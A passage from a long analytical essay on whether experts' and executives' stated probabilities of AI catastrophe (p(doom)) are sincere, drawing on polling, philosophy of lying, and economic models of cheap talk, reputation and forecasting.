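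In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested a compromise in focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the narrative that worked with every group began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, and raised catastrophe only at the end. Comparing AI with other dangers seems riskier. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that some Americans rejected the one-sentence statement on extinction because it put AI beside nuclear war and pandemics, which they considered far worse. Some of them might still have supported action on AI.

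Wording may matter less when people are asked about policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters continued to support oversight of AI when pollsters framed the question in different ways, and most items presented each option with the strongest objection to it. The institute campaigns for such oversight, so it had an incentive to publish this finding. If the finding holds up, an advocate who misstates her probability to win support for safety rules risks her credibility to persuade people who mostly agree with her already.

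### Nobody has varied the percentage

None of these researchers told some people that an expert puts the risk at 5%, told others that the same expert puts it at 50%, and compared the results. Whether a lower or a higher figure persuades more people is therefore untested for AI catastrophe.

The closest evidence comes from an AI Impacts poll that wasn't designed to test this. Of all the arguments in the poll, the appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's p(doom). A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* noticed that this text gave the experts' figure as around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so more than half learned that experts were less worried than they were, which was a sensible reason to lower their own estimates. If this explains the result, a modest figure can reassure people it was meant to alarm. But only about 45 people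 read each argument, so the result could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that people will adopt almost any number they are shown. Participants in the same poll gave lower probabilities when they had to press a button for a range, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look normal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction in two ways. The median was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. People whose answers can move that far have no firm opinion for a speaker to overcome, but they may not keep the new number for long or act on it.

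The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could tell different groups of readers that a scientist puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 10%, 50% or 95%, keeping the scientist, outcome and deadline the same. They could then measure how likely readers think the catastrophe is, how much they trust the scientist, and whether they support a given policy. Each group would need about 4,400 participants to give a good chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in support for the policy. The largest of Hoes and Gilardi's studies had about 1,200 per group.

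### Rain forecasts and false alarms

Weather forecasters have raised the probabilities they give the public. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The government's forecasts didn't have this fault, so the channel could have been more accurate. It was protecting itself from complaints, because viewers are angry when rain they weren't warned about ruins a picnic but treat an unexpectedly dry afternoon as good luck.

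The people who inflated this small probability knew the true one, and doing so didn't ruin the channel. But it made the figure less useful to viewers. If a stated 20% can mean either 5% or 20%, a viewer who would cancel a wedding at 20% and go ahead at 5% no longer knows what to do.

Larger exaggerations do seem to reduce a forecaster's influence. In an experiment Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, with a heavy penalty if the roads froze untreated. They had a temperature forecast and a computer's recommendation, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the recommendation was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing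 improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the recommendation.

For AI, this suggests that an honest percentage could protect a speaker's credibility better than a bare warning, because people who hear "30%" already know that the bad outcome may well not happen. But those participants found out every night whether the road had frozen, and Weather Channel viewers can also check the forecast against the weather. People get no such feedback on a 30% chance of extinction, so a speaker doesn't lose trust through false alarms by inflating the figure, or earn trust by stating it honestly.

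The public may judge the speaker by other things she has said. Critics already cite OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm, and they will have more examples as the deadlines in other warnings pass. If Soares says that humanity has less than a one-half chance of lasting another decade, and humanity is still here in 2036, many people will say he was wrong, even though his figure allowed for that outcome. Whatever a speaker gains now by inflating a figure with a short deadline, she will lose credibility if the deadline passes without a catastrophe, and other people who worry about AI will lose some too.

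### Warnings that change the risk

The boldest defence of inflating the figure is that if enough people hear that catastrophe is likely, they will act to prevent it, and nobody will mind that the number was too high.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, used similar reasoning to explain why he is optimistic. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk is fairly high, but that if p(doom) really were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to bring it down. He was describing what he expects people to do, and he didn't say that he or anyone else should exaggerate. But his answer contains two different probabilities. Suppose that the risk is 60% if humanity carries on as it is and 5% if it responds seriously, and that a speaker thinks a serious response 70% likely. Her overall probability is

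0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 5% = 21.5%

The same person can sincerely say 60% or 21.5%, depending on whether her figure allows for the chance that people will step in to prevent the catastrophe. The Harvard survey excluded most of that chance by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The main AI Impacts question includes it, which is one reason the Harvard answers were so much higher. Soares thinks that people whose figure is fairly low only because they expect humanity to come to its senses should also say that humanity is now heading for disaster.

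He has a point, because stating a figure that is based on an expected response can make that response less likely. If the public hears "about 20%", relaxes, and becomes only 40% likely to respond seriously, the risk rises to 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 5%, or 38%. The speaker's estimate was sincere when she made it but became too low because she stated it publicly.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing their forecast. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of a serious response equals whatever figure the public hears and believes. The risk is then 27% if the public hears 60%, and 49% if it hears 20%. Only one figure, about 39%, is still correct after everyone has heard it. Finding that figure would require knowing how the public reacts to each number, and nobody has measured this. The calculation also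 assumes that everyone believes the figure, but one researcher in one interview will hardly change the risk, so she can usually ignore her own influence and say what she thinks.

Even a speaker who is sure that a high number would save lives doesn't need to exaggerate. If she puts the overall risk at 21.5% but believes it would be 60% without government action, she can honestly tell an audience that the risk is 60% unless governments act. This gives them both an alarming number and a reason to act. The number becomes misleading if she or a newspaper leaves out the condition.

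## Is a stated probability a report of belief or an act of persuasion?

When Evan Hubinger wrote that he puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, he told readers what he thought, warned them of a danger and backed a colleague who had just resigned. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin studied how people can do several things with one sentence. In lectures at Harvard in 1955, published as *How to Do Things with Words*, he pointed out that an official who pronounces a couple married is making a marriage rather than describing one. He came to think that ordinary statements are also actions, or *speech acts*. He separated what people do *in* saying something, such as reporting or warning, from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as frightening someone or changing their vote.

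A stated probability can persuade people and still be an honest report, because persuasion is an effect of speaking. To judge whether a speaker shifted the figure away from what she believes, we have to ask what she commits herself to by stating it. Someone who makes a report commits herself to its being true, much as someone who makes a promise commits herself to keeping it.

In the podcast interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls many predictions "veiled commands". She thinks "It's going to rain tomorrow" really means "take your umbrella", and that tech executives who describe the future are often trying to bring it about. But the listener has a reason to take an umbrella only because the forecaster has told him that rain is likely. If she privately expected sunshine, he could complain that she had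 misinformed him, even if she had good reasons for wanting him to carry an umbrella. Someone who uses a probability to give advice is still answerable for the probability.

### What "there is a 20% chance" could mean

On the simplest reading, a speaker who says "20%" is reporting her own credence. This suits the question "what's your p(doom)?", which asks for her opinion. She is insincere, on this reading, if she knows her credence is something else. But this reading makes disagreement hard to explain. Jensen Huang says 0% and Geoffrey Hinton says 10%, and if each were only describing himself, both could be right.

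The philosopher Seth Yalcin found another problem with this reading in *Epistemic Modals* (2007). Adapted to AI, his argument asks us to compare two requests:

- Suppose that AI will kill everyone and I think it probably won't.
- Suppose that AI will kill everyone and it probably won't.

The first is easy to follow, because people can be wrong about the future, but the second sounds like a contradiction. So "probably" can't simply be short for "I think it probable". Yalcin proposes instead that the speaker *expresses* a degree of confidence without describing herself as having it, much as someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. On this view, the speaker also invites her hearers to share that confidence, which explains how Huang and Hinton can disagree. She is insincere if she lacks the confidence she expresses.

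Sarah Moss develops a related view in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). She argues that people can believe, assert and even know something probabilistic, such as that rain is 80% likely. A stated probability can then be sincere without being knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can.

Or the speaker may be giving advice about how worried to be. She might privately believe 5% but think that people should prepare as if the risk were 20%, because preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. Her advice is sincere if she thinks they should prepare that much. But her hearers may add their own safety margin. If she multiplies 5% by four and a cautious official multiplies by four again, he will prepare for an 80% risk. A speaker who means her number as advice therefore has to say so, or people will use it as a probability.

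### When a wrong number is a lie

The usual definition of a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. In *Lying and Certainty*, Neri Marsili shows why this definition doesn't work well for beliefs that come in degrees. He imagines a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain it has none, he is lying. If he thinks the weapons are probably there, he has overstated his confidence but hasn't lied. If he thinks they probably aren't there, most of us would call him a liar, although he doesn't fully believe his statement is false.

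Marsili therefore proposes that a speaker lies if she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. He prefers this to two tests suggested by the philosopher Thomas Carson. One requires the speaker to think the statement is at least probably false, which might excuse George if he were only 60% sure that there were no weapons. The other requires only that she doesn't believe it to be true, which would count people with no opinion as liars.

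In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Matthew Benton (2018) also wants to distinguish lying from mere insincerity, which is asserting something one doesn't believe. People object more strongly to a statement the speaker thinks is very likely false than to one she thinks is about as likely as not, and he thinks a credence-based theory should preserve this difference.

Probabilities are harder to judge, because someone who gives a 15% chance of extinction hasn't asserted that extinction will happen. For statements like this, Marsili compares the confidence the speaker expresses with the confidence she has, and calls her insincere if the two differ significantly. Whether she has lied also depends on how firmly she commits herself. Someone who says "perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant" hasn't promised anything, and if she doesn't intend to buy one, Marsili would say she misled her hearer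 without lying.

He adds that people judge understatement less harshly than overstatement. If George thinks it 75% likely that the weapons exist, "certainly" and "perhaps" both misrepresent his confidence, but "perhaps" sounds merely prudent. People who deflate their p(doom) can't defend themselves by saying that they claimed too little, because understating the chance of a catastrophe means overstating the chance of avoiding it. A minister who hears "15%" and cuts the budget for AI safety is relying on the implied 85% chance that no catastrophe happens.

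A better defence considers how the statement affects the hearer's beliefs. In 2017 the philosopher Sam Fox Krauss proposed that liars expect to expose their hearers to a risk of less accurate beliefs. Suppose a researcher who puts the probability at 55% is speaking to an official who puts it at 2%. She expects him to dismiss 55% as absurd and stay at 2%, but to move to 10% if she says 15%. By her own estimate, he would then be 45 points off instead of 53, so she expects the false figure to make his belief more accurate.

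Benton rejected Krauss's test, partly because it does not distinguish some lies from truthful statements. The defence also has a practical weakness, because a public figure reaches more than one official. Someone who starts at 40% might hear "15%" and drop to 30%, which takes him further from what the researcher believes. An official whose estimate moves closer to hers still has a false belief about her opinion, and he may repeat it to others as an expert's view.

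### Four ways to say less than 55%

The table applies these distinctions to a researcher whose own reasoning leads her to a probability of 55%. In the first two rows her credence is also 55%, but in the last two it is 15% because she has given weight to her colleagues' opinions.

| What she says | Her credence | Is it a lie? | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15%" | 55% | yes | yes |
| "at least 10%" | 55% | not on most accounts | yes, if people take it as her best guess |
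| "15%", without mentioning her colleagues | 15% | no | only about how she reached it |
| "My own reasoning gives 55%, but allowing for other people's views I say 15%" | 15% | no | no, unless someone repeats only half of it |

If the interviewer has asked what she believes, and she says 15% when she believes 55%, she is clearly lying. Her answer even meets the stricter standard that Benton discusses in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, that a liar says something she knows to be untrue. She knows roughly what her own estimate is, even though nobody knows the true chance of extinction, so she knows that 15% misreports it.

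If we treat the figure as an expression of confidence, whether she is lying depends on her credence. By saying 15%, she conveys that the catastrophe probably won't happen. If her credence is 55%, she thinks this is more likely false than true, so she is lying by Marsili's test. If her credence is 45%, she thinks it is slightly more likely true than false. She is still insincere, because she has taken 30 points off her real figure, but it is less clear that she is lying. It seems odd for so much to depend on whether her credence is just above or just below one half, and this is a reason to judge her by what the interviewer asked.

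A speaker who says "at least 10%" while believing the probability is 55% has said something true. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, retells a story about Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on the Nile, didn't recognise him, and asked whether Athanasius was close at hand. He replied, "He is not far from here," and they hurried on. Most philosophers would say that he misled them without lying, though Marsili notes that some count misleading as a kind of lying. The founders of Conjecture also take this view.

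A lower bound differs from an understated estimate in what the speaker can add without contradicting herself. She can say "at least 10%, and I think it's more likely than not", but she can't sensibly say "15%, by which I mean 55%". The lower bound only suggests that her credence is near 10%, and she can easily correct that impression. If she leaves it uncorrected to keep the official calm, she is shading, even though her statement is true.

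The researcher who has sincerely moved to 15% in deference to others reports her credence correctly. She misleads a listener only if he thinks the number is her independent judgement. If he asks what she would estimate from her own arguments alone and she still says 15%, she is lying, even though 15% is an honest answer to the question of what she believes overall.

Hinton gave METR both of his figures, and explained that the higher one was his own view and the lower range took other people's views into account. He therefore can't fairly be accused of deceiving his audience, even if he hadn't fully deferred to his colleagues. But people who hear only one of the figures could still be misled. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay on a forum for people who worry about AI, offers Hinton's belief in a more than 50% chance of everyone's death as a reason to take the arguments seriously, and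 doesn't mention the lower range.

### Numbers that report no belief

So far we have assumed that the speaker has a degree of belief, which her stated probability may or may not match. Some critics suspect that she has no such belief.

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Marsili gives the example of a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for and tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. An executive who had never thought about extinction might likewise say "about 10%" because it sounds responsible. He would be pretending to have a credence rather than misreporting one he has.

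Shendruk calls p(doom) "bullshit", and Talking Points Memo compares it to late-night talk in a student dormitory. Both mainly object that the numbers have no method behind them. But bullshit in Frankfurt's sense requires indifference to the truth, and someone who is only guessing can still care a great deal about the answer.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda avoided the problem by refusing to give a number. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a forum post, quotes him telling an interviewer that he wasn't particularly confident in any figure, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. He withheld a number because he didn't think he had a good one, which is different from misstating a belief.

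Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different kind of empty statement in *Professing and Cheering* (2007). He had watched a pagan on a discussion panel explain at length that a giant primordial cow had helped create the world. He concluded that she was cheering for paganism, as a fan cheers for a team, rather than trying to convince the audience or even herself.

He has since made a similar complaint about p(doom). In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he says the number serves socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He also warns that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas about what will happen, and that most people lack the training to express their beliefs this way. Talking Points Memo, writing as an outsider, noticed the same habit of identifying with a number and imagined insiders introducing themselves as "an under 10%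 guy" or "an over 10% guy".

People judge one another by the probabilities they state. According to *In partial defence of p(doom)*, someone who builds advanced AI and gives a probability below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". An answer of 80% leads to a conversation about what they should do next. The essay defends asking the question honestly, but an engineer who knew a low answer would be judged this way would have a reason to give a higher one. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread, a commenter complained that people on both sides recommend ignoring anyone whose number is too high or too low.

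Anna Salamon, who writes about reasoning and group behaviour, coined the term *narrative syncing* in 2022 for sentences that look like factual claims but mainly establish what a group will say or assume. A child who announces that the sand is lava is telling the other children what game they are playing. A manager who says "we care about safety here" may be doing something similar, and a new employee who asked for evidence would seem to have missed the point.

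### Did Hubinger mean it?

Hubinger's post is a useful test because he seems to have expected these suspicions. Newport quotes its opening words, "Jacob is correct here", in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and Axios quotes the rest of the sentence, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

The word "earnestly" is weak evidence that Hubinger was reporting a belief, because someone cheering for his side would use it too. Jacob Coxon had already written that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Hubinger was confirming a colleague's claim in the colleague's words and speaking for a group, and we would expect narrative syncing in that situation. He also applied "earnestly" to the statement that AI *could* kill all humans, which someone with a credence of 1% could accept.

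He gave the probability in the next sentence, where he changed from "we" to "I personally", which would be a strange way to set a group's shared position. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which the company probably didn't want to advertise. He specified an outcome and a deadline, and soon added that the risk from today's models is low. Someone indifferent to the truth would have little reason to make these distinctions. He might still have been showing support for a different group, the people across several companies who worry about AI and would have welcomed his number. But he leads a team that studies the problem, so he has probably thought about it enough to have an opinion.

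Other evidence concerns insiders in general. Newport, a sceptic about superintelligence, writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that talking to people connected to the AI companies has increasingly convinced him that their futurist ideas drive much of their irresponsible behaviour. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes a belief that would explain such behaviour. He says many AI researchers think the first superintelligence will stop all rival projects, so anyone who hopes to build a safe one has to hurry before someone else builds a dangerous one. People who only professed to believe in superintelligence would feel no such urgency. This evidence doesn't confirm Hubinger's 10%, but it makes it hard to dismiss everything insiders say on the subject as insincere.

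Hubinger could also have been doing several things at once, just as a churchgoer who recites a creed shows that she belongs to the congregation and may also believe every word of it. The first sentence of his post is best read as partly a show of solidarity, and the second as a report of his opinion.

### Does a percentage claim too much authority?

Three critics objected in September 2026 that even a sincere figure can mislead the public. Bryan Cantrill began *The contagion of fear* (2026) by confessing to a prank. When he was a first-year computer science student, he and some friends ran into a room full of people writing term papers and shouted that a virus was spreading through their machines. People screamed and pulled out cables, and some lost their work. When the students admitted the prank, some of their victims didn't believe them.

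Cantrill, who now builds computers, concluded that because the public trusts experts, they have to be especially careful when they raise an alarm. He objected that Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons without being an expert on either. The comparison with the prank is unfair in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger and Coxon seem to believe what they say. But a false alarm can cause just as much panic when the person raising it is sincere.

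Jake Gold, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), applied the objection to the number itself. A journalist who hears "10%" from the head of a research team at Anthropic assumes it is an expert's estimate backed by evidence. Epidemiologists who forecast the course of Covid-19 had earlier outbreaks to compare it with, but nobody has anything like that for extinction by AI. Gold accepts that technical people use such probabilities among themselves to compare beliefs and track how they change, but he wants them to warn the public without numbers.

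Shendruk wrote that a well-known expert's p(doom) rests only on the expert's reputation. She also pointed out that Grace and colleagues, who run the large surveys of AI researchers, acknowledge signs that these researchers aren't accurate forecasters.

Coverage of Hubinger's post gives the critics some support. He offered a personal opinion about the next decade. Shendruk quoted it correctly, then described it as a chance of extinction by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the same change and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", apparently confusing Hubinger with Coxon. Cantrill also attributed the figure to Coxon. All three kept the number but changed its author, its deadline or both, and they gave little weight to the words "I personally think".

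In *Other Minds* (1946), Austin wrote that someone who says "I know" gives other people her word and lets them rely on her authority, while someone who says "I believe" doesn't go that far. The critics hear an expert's percentage as a kind of "I know", but many of the people who state one ask us to take it as "I believe". Hinton calls his own figures wild guesses. The essay in defence of p(doom) ends with a figure of about 80% and a warning that its writer is "widely uncalibrated on such things". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, Dario Amodei (2026) went further and told readers that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

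One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* described such a number as a summary of his thoughts, like the last sentence of an essay. People learn his conclusion from it but very little about how he reached it. A bookmaker's 10% and a researcher's 10% may express the same degree of confidence, even though the bookmaker's is based on thousands of past races. One more race hardly changes the bookmaker's figure, while a single good argument might move the researcher's from 10% to 30%. A speaker can therefore be sincere about her credence and still give people a false idea of how firm it is.

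Even Véliz, who says that predictions about AI vary so much "because we are clueless", thinks that superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more pessimistic experts, according to The Irish Times. The two views are compatible, because a person can think the evidence is very poor and still find one estimate more plausible than another.

Leaving out the number, as Gold recommends, would remove the false precision but make the warning harder to interpret. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Vague words also make shading easier, since a speaker who believes extinction is 55% likely can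 call it "a serious possibility" to any audience and let each listener infer a number.

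## How should a listener allow for the speaker's motives?

A listener who suspects that a speaker has shaded a probability must decide in which direction to correct it and by how much. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with financial analysts and policy advisers in mind. Their models show how much a listener can learn from a speaker with a known motive, and why some obvious corrections backfire, but not what a particular speaker believes.

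### What a biased speaker can still tell us

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check. A stated p(doom) comes close, because only the speaker knows her credence and no later event will expose a false report of it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed speaker can convey through cheap talk to a listener who wants something slightly different.

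If a speaker and her listener want exactly the same thing, she can tell him her exact figure and he can believe it. But suppose she is a campaigner who wants him to be a little more worried than she is. If he believed every figure, she would add a few points to each. He would learn to subtract them, and she would have to add more. He therefore can't rely on her exact figures, though she can still credibly give him a rough one. Crawford and Sobel proved that she will reveal only which of several ranges her information falls in, and that the two can generally communicate more when their interests are closer.

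Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example in *Lecture 4*, from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Adapted to p(doom), the example assumes that the speaker's credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and that she wants the listener's estimate to be a fixed number of points higher. If she wants it to be 5 points higher, she can convey at most which of three ranges her credence falls in: below 13%, from 13% to 47%, or above 47%.

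A speaker whose credence is 13.3%, right on the first boundary, wants the listener to believe 18.3%. He will guess 6.7%, the middle of the lowest range, if she says "low", and 30% if she says "medium". Both guesses are 11.7 points from what she wants, so she has no preference between the two words. Anyone with a lower credence prefers "low" and anyone with a slightly higher one prefers "medium", so nobody gains by naming the wrong range.

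For the boundaries to balance like this, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the number of points she wants to add. The ranges soon use up the scale:

| Points the speaker wants to add | Most ranges she can convey | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | she can give her exact credence |
| 1 | 7 | 2%, 9%, 19%, 33%, 51%, 74% |
| 5 | 3 | 13%, 47% |
| 10 | 2 | 30% |
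| 25 or more | 1 | none, so her words carry no information |

A speaker with a stake in what the listener believes may say "20%", but a listener who knows her motive learns no more from this than from "medium". A precise figure from such a speaker may therefore be only a rough one.

A campaigner who wants to alarm people has little reason to understate the probability, so her low figures are better evidence of what she believes than her high ones. The reverse is true of an executive who wants to reassure people.

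Real listeners don't know exactly how many points a speaker wants to add, or even whether she wants to add or subtract. Many people also dislike lying, which the model doesn't include. So we shouldn't take the boundaries in the table literally. But the general result, that only rough statements can still be credible when speaker and audience have different interests, fits the way executives say "not zero" or "more than 10%". Executives who were honestly uncertain would say the same things, so these statements don't show that anyone is being strategic.

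Wolitzky also describes a case, from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a speaker with an obvious motive can still be believed. A seller has two products and wants only to make a sale. Nobody would believe him if he praised both, but he can credibly say which is better because he earns the same whichever one the customer buys. In their example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the customer is better off too. Similarly, a campaigner who wants people to be as frightened as possible might answer honestly if asked whether loss of control or deliberate misuse is the greater danger, provided she doesn't mind which of them frightens people. Interviewers usually ask for the overall figure, which she has more reason to exaggerate.

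### The suspected salesman

The simplest way to allow for a motive is to ask how often people with that motive would make the same statement whatever they believed. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

A listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to believe that the probability of AI catastrophe is 1%, 10% or 25%, so his average estimate of her belief is 12% before she speaks. He also thinks 70% of people in her position say what they believe. The other 30% say 25% whatever they believe, because a frightening figure helps them sell something, as critics of the AI companies allege. She says 25%.

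Imagine 300 speakers like her. Of the 210 sincere ones, 70 believe 25% and say so. All 90 salesmen also say 25%, though their credences are spread evenly over the three values and average 12%. That makes 160 people who say 25%, and their average credence is

(70 × 25% + 90 × 12%) / 160 = 17.7%

The listener should therefore raise his estimate of her credence from 12% to about 18%. He should also become more suspicious, since only 70 of the 160 speakers who say 25% are sincere, which lowers the chance that she is sincere from 70% to 44%. She probably still believes 25%, because 30 of the 90 salesmen happen to believe the figure they recite, so 100 of the 160 speakers believe it.

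| Share of speakers who are sincere | Chance that one who says 25% is sincere | Her expected credence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 75% | 22% |
| 70% | 44% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% | 12% |

The listener's estimate never drops below the 12% he started with, however suspicious he becomes. If he is certain that the speaker is a salesman, he learns nothing from her figure and should keep his original estimate. Dario Amodei's commercial interests alone don't justify concluding that he privately considers the risk negligible. That conclusion would also require evidence that the people who exaggerate are mainly those with very low credences.

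The listener also shouldn't discount every answer the speaker might give. If she had said 1% or 10%, he could have taken it at face value, because in this example no salesman gives either number.

These estimates concern only what the speaker believes. How far they should change the listener's own probability of catastrophe depends on how much he thinks the speaker knows, since even a sincere speaker may know very little.

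### The feared alarmist

Unlike the salesman, who wants to be believed now, an honest adviser may shade her answer so that people will believe her later. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the official she advises wants. One of its examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to look soft on communism. Her advice was sound, but a communist sympathiser would have given the same advice.

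For AI, suppose, again with purely illustrative numbers, that an official asks 100 advisers whether the risk of catastrophe is high or low. Thirty are alarmists who always say "high". The other 70 are sincere, and half of them see grounds for "high". So 65 advisers say "high", of whom 35 are sincere. The official first thought each adviser 70% likely to be sincere, but he now puts that at 35/65, or 54%, for anyone who said "high". He is certain that the 35 who said "low" are sincere, because alarmists never say "low".

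An honest adviser who sees grounds for alarm therefore loses credibility with the listener if she says so, and would gain it if she said the risk was low. If she expects to advise him again, she may call the risk low today so that he will listen to her later. She doesn't want to mislead him about anything else, and she may sincerely think he will make better decisions in the long run if he trusts her.

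Morris showed that an adviser's reputation suffers even when her warning comes true. Suppose that sincere advisers judge the risk correctly three times out of four. By Morris's formula, the official's trust in an adviser who said "high" falls from 70% to 64% if the danger turns out to be real, and to 37% if it doesn't. Being right helps her only a little, because the alarmists were right too. If the danger is human extinction, the official will have no result to check, so his trust would stay at 54%, its level after the warning.

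In Morris's model, she advises the official twice, and he follows her advice more closely the more he trusts her. With the numbers above, she does better by telling the truth the first time unless the second decision matters about 21 times as much as the first. If she falsely says "low", the official prepares far too little now, whereas the trust she loses by telling the truth makes his next decision only slightly worse.

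This result is reassuring when a speaker is advising on a decision that matters greatly in itself. It is less reassuring for a minor hearing or a television interview, especially if she believes the crucial decisions about superintelligence are still a few years away. She may also care about her reputation for other reasons, such as promotion, in which case much smaller stakes could tempt her to misstate her beliefs.

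Geoffrey Hinton has similarly held back his views on AI consciousness to protect his influence on safety, although he has not said the opposite of what he thinks.

If most honest advisers gave in to this temptation, "low" would mean little, because people would say it whatever they thought. The few who still said "high" would look even more like alarmists, and the real alarmists would have a reason to say "low" too. Morris proved that if advisers care enough about their reputations, the official learns nothing from any of them. The official's suspicion is enough to cause this, even if no adviser is dishonest by nature.

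Suspicion also has benefits, because it can make real alarmists tone down their claims and, over time, helps the official work out whom to trust. Morris found that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest warnings. The problem disappears if the adviser can prove what she knows, so an official who wants frank answers should ask for evidence he can check, such as test results, as well as her overall impression.

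So far the official has suspected only alarmists. In public debate, people also suspect that anyone who gives a very low figure is defending the AI industry. Morris mentions the case of two kinds of adviser, biased in opposite directions. If advisers can say only "high" or "low", an honest one can speak freely, because the official is suspicious of both answers. But if they can choose from many answers, Morris expects them to cluster in the middle, where they don't seem biased either way.

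Speakers may cluster at 10% or 20% because those figures let them sound worried without sounding fanatical, and because many well-known people have given them. But sincere opinion could explain the clustering just as well, since researchers give similar figures in surveys that don't publish their names.

### Herding and showing off

People may also shade a forecast to look well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two ways economic forecasters can do this, which lead to opposite errors.

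Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year. A forecaster's own analysis points to 6%, and she considers it exactly as reliable as the general expectation, so her honest forecast is 4%, halfway between the two. If she publishes 4% and her clients assume she is being honest, they will work out that her analysis pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of about 4%, so she expects that analysis to look inaccurate when the result comes in. She would look better informed if clients thought her analysis had pointed to 4%. To give that impression, she has to publish 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%.

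A contest has the opposite effect. If only the most accurate entrant wins, and most of her rivals forecast growth close to 2%, she gains little by being right when many others are too. She should move her forecast away from theirs, because few others will share the prize if growth does turn out to be unusual. For a contest with very many entrants, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a forecast of about 4.5%.

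| What the forecaster wants | What she publishes |
|---|---|
| to be as accurate as possible | 4% |
| to look well informed to clients who take her at face value | 3% |
| to win a contest against many rivals | about 4.5% |

Clients who know about the first temptation will stop taking the forecaster's statements literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that her forecasts then become vague instead of biased. In the simplest case, she can credibly convey only whether she expects growth to be above or below the general expectation. Forecasters who want a reputation for accuracy therefore end up less useful than they could have been.

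Ottaviani and Sørensen report that their evidence fitted the contest model better, since high forecasts had tended to prove too high. Older forecasters also stray further from the consensus. One explanation is that they know how good they are, and confident forecasters have a reason to be bold.

An audience can't check a p(doom) against an outcome, so it can judge a speaker only by comparing her with other speakers. An academic who wants to seem sensible therefore has a reason to stay close to the figures that respected colleagues give. An author competing with twenty others for one television interview has a reason to stand out. Many people are in both positions. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and ordinary bias in one model. If we know only that a speaker cares about her reputation, we can't tell whether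 to adjust her figure up or down.

An audience's expectations can also change how honest people are. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran a laboratory experiment in which evaluators judged how well informed reporters were from their reports. The reporters were more likely to tell the truth when the evaluators assumed that reporters always do.

### If everyone halves the campaigner's figure

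A rule of thumb such as "campaigners exaggerate, so halve whatever they say" affects the campaigners. In this third illustration, all listeners follow that rule, and every campaigner knows they do.

If listeners halve every campaigner's number, an honest campaigner who says 20% leaves them believing that she thinks 10%. To tell them that her credence is 20%, she has to say 40%. The listeners then arrive at the right number and halving seems justified, although it was the reason she exaggerated. A newcomer who doesn't know that listeners do this and says what she thinks will misinform them.

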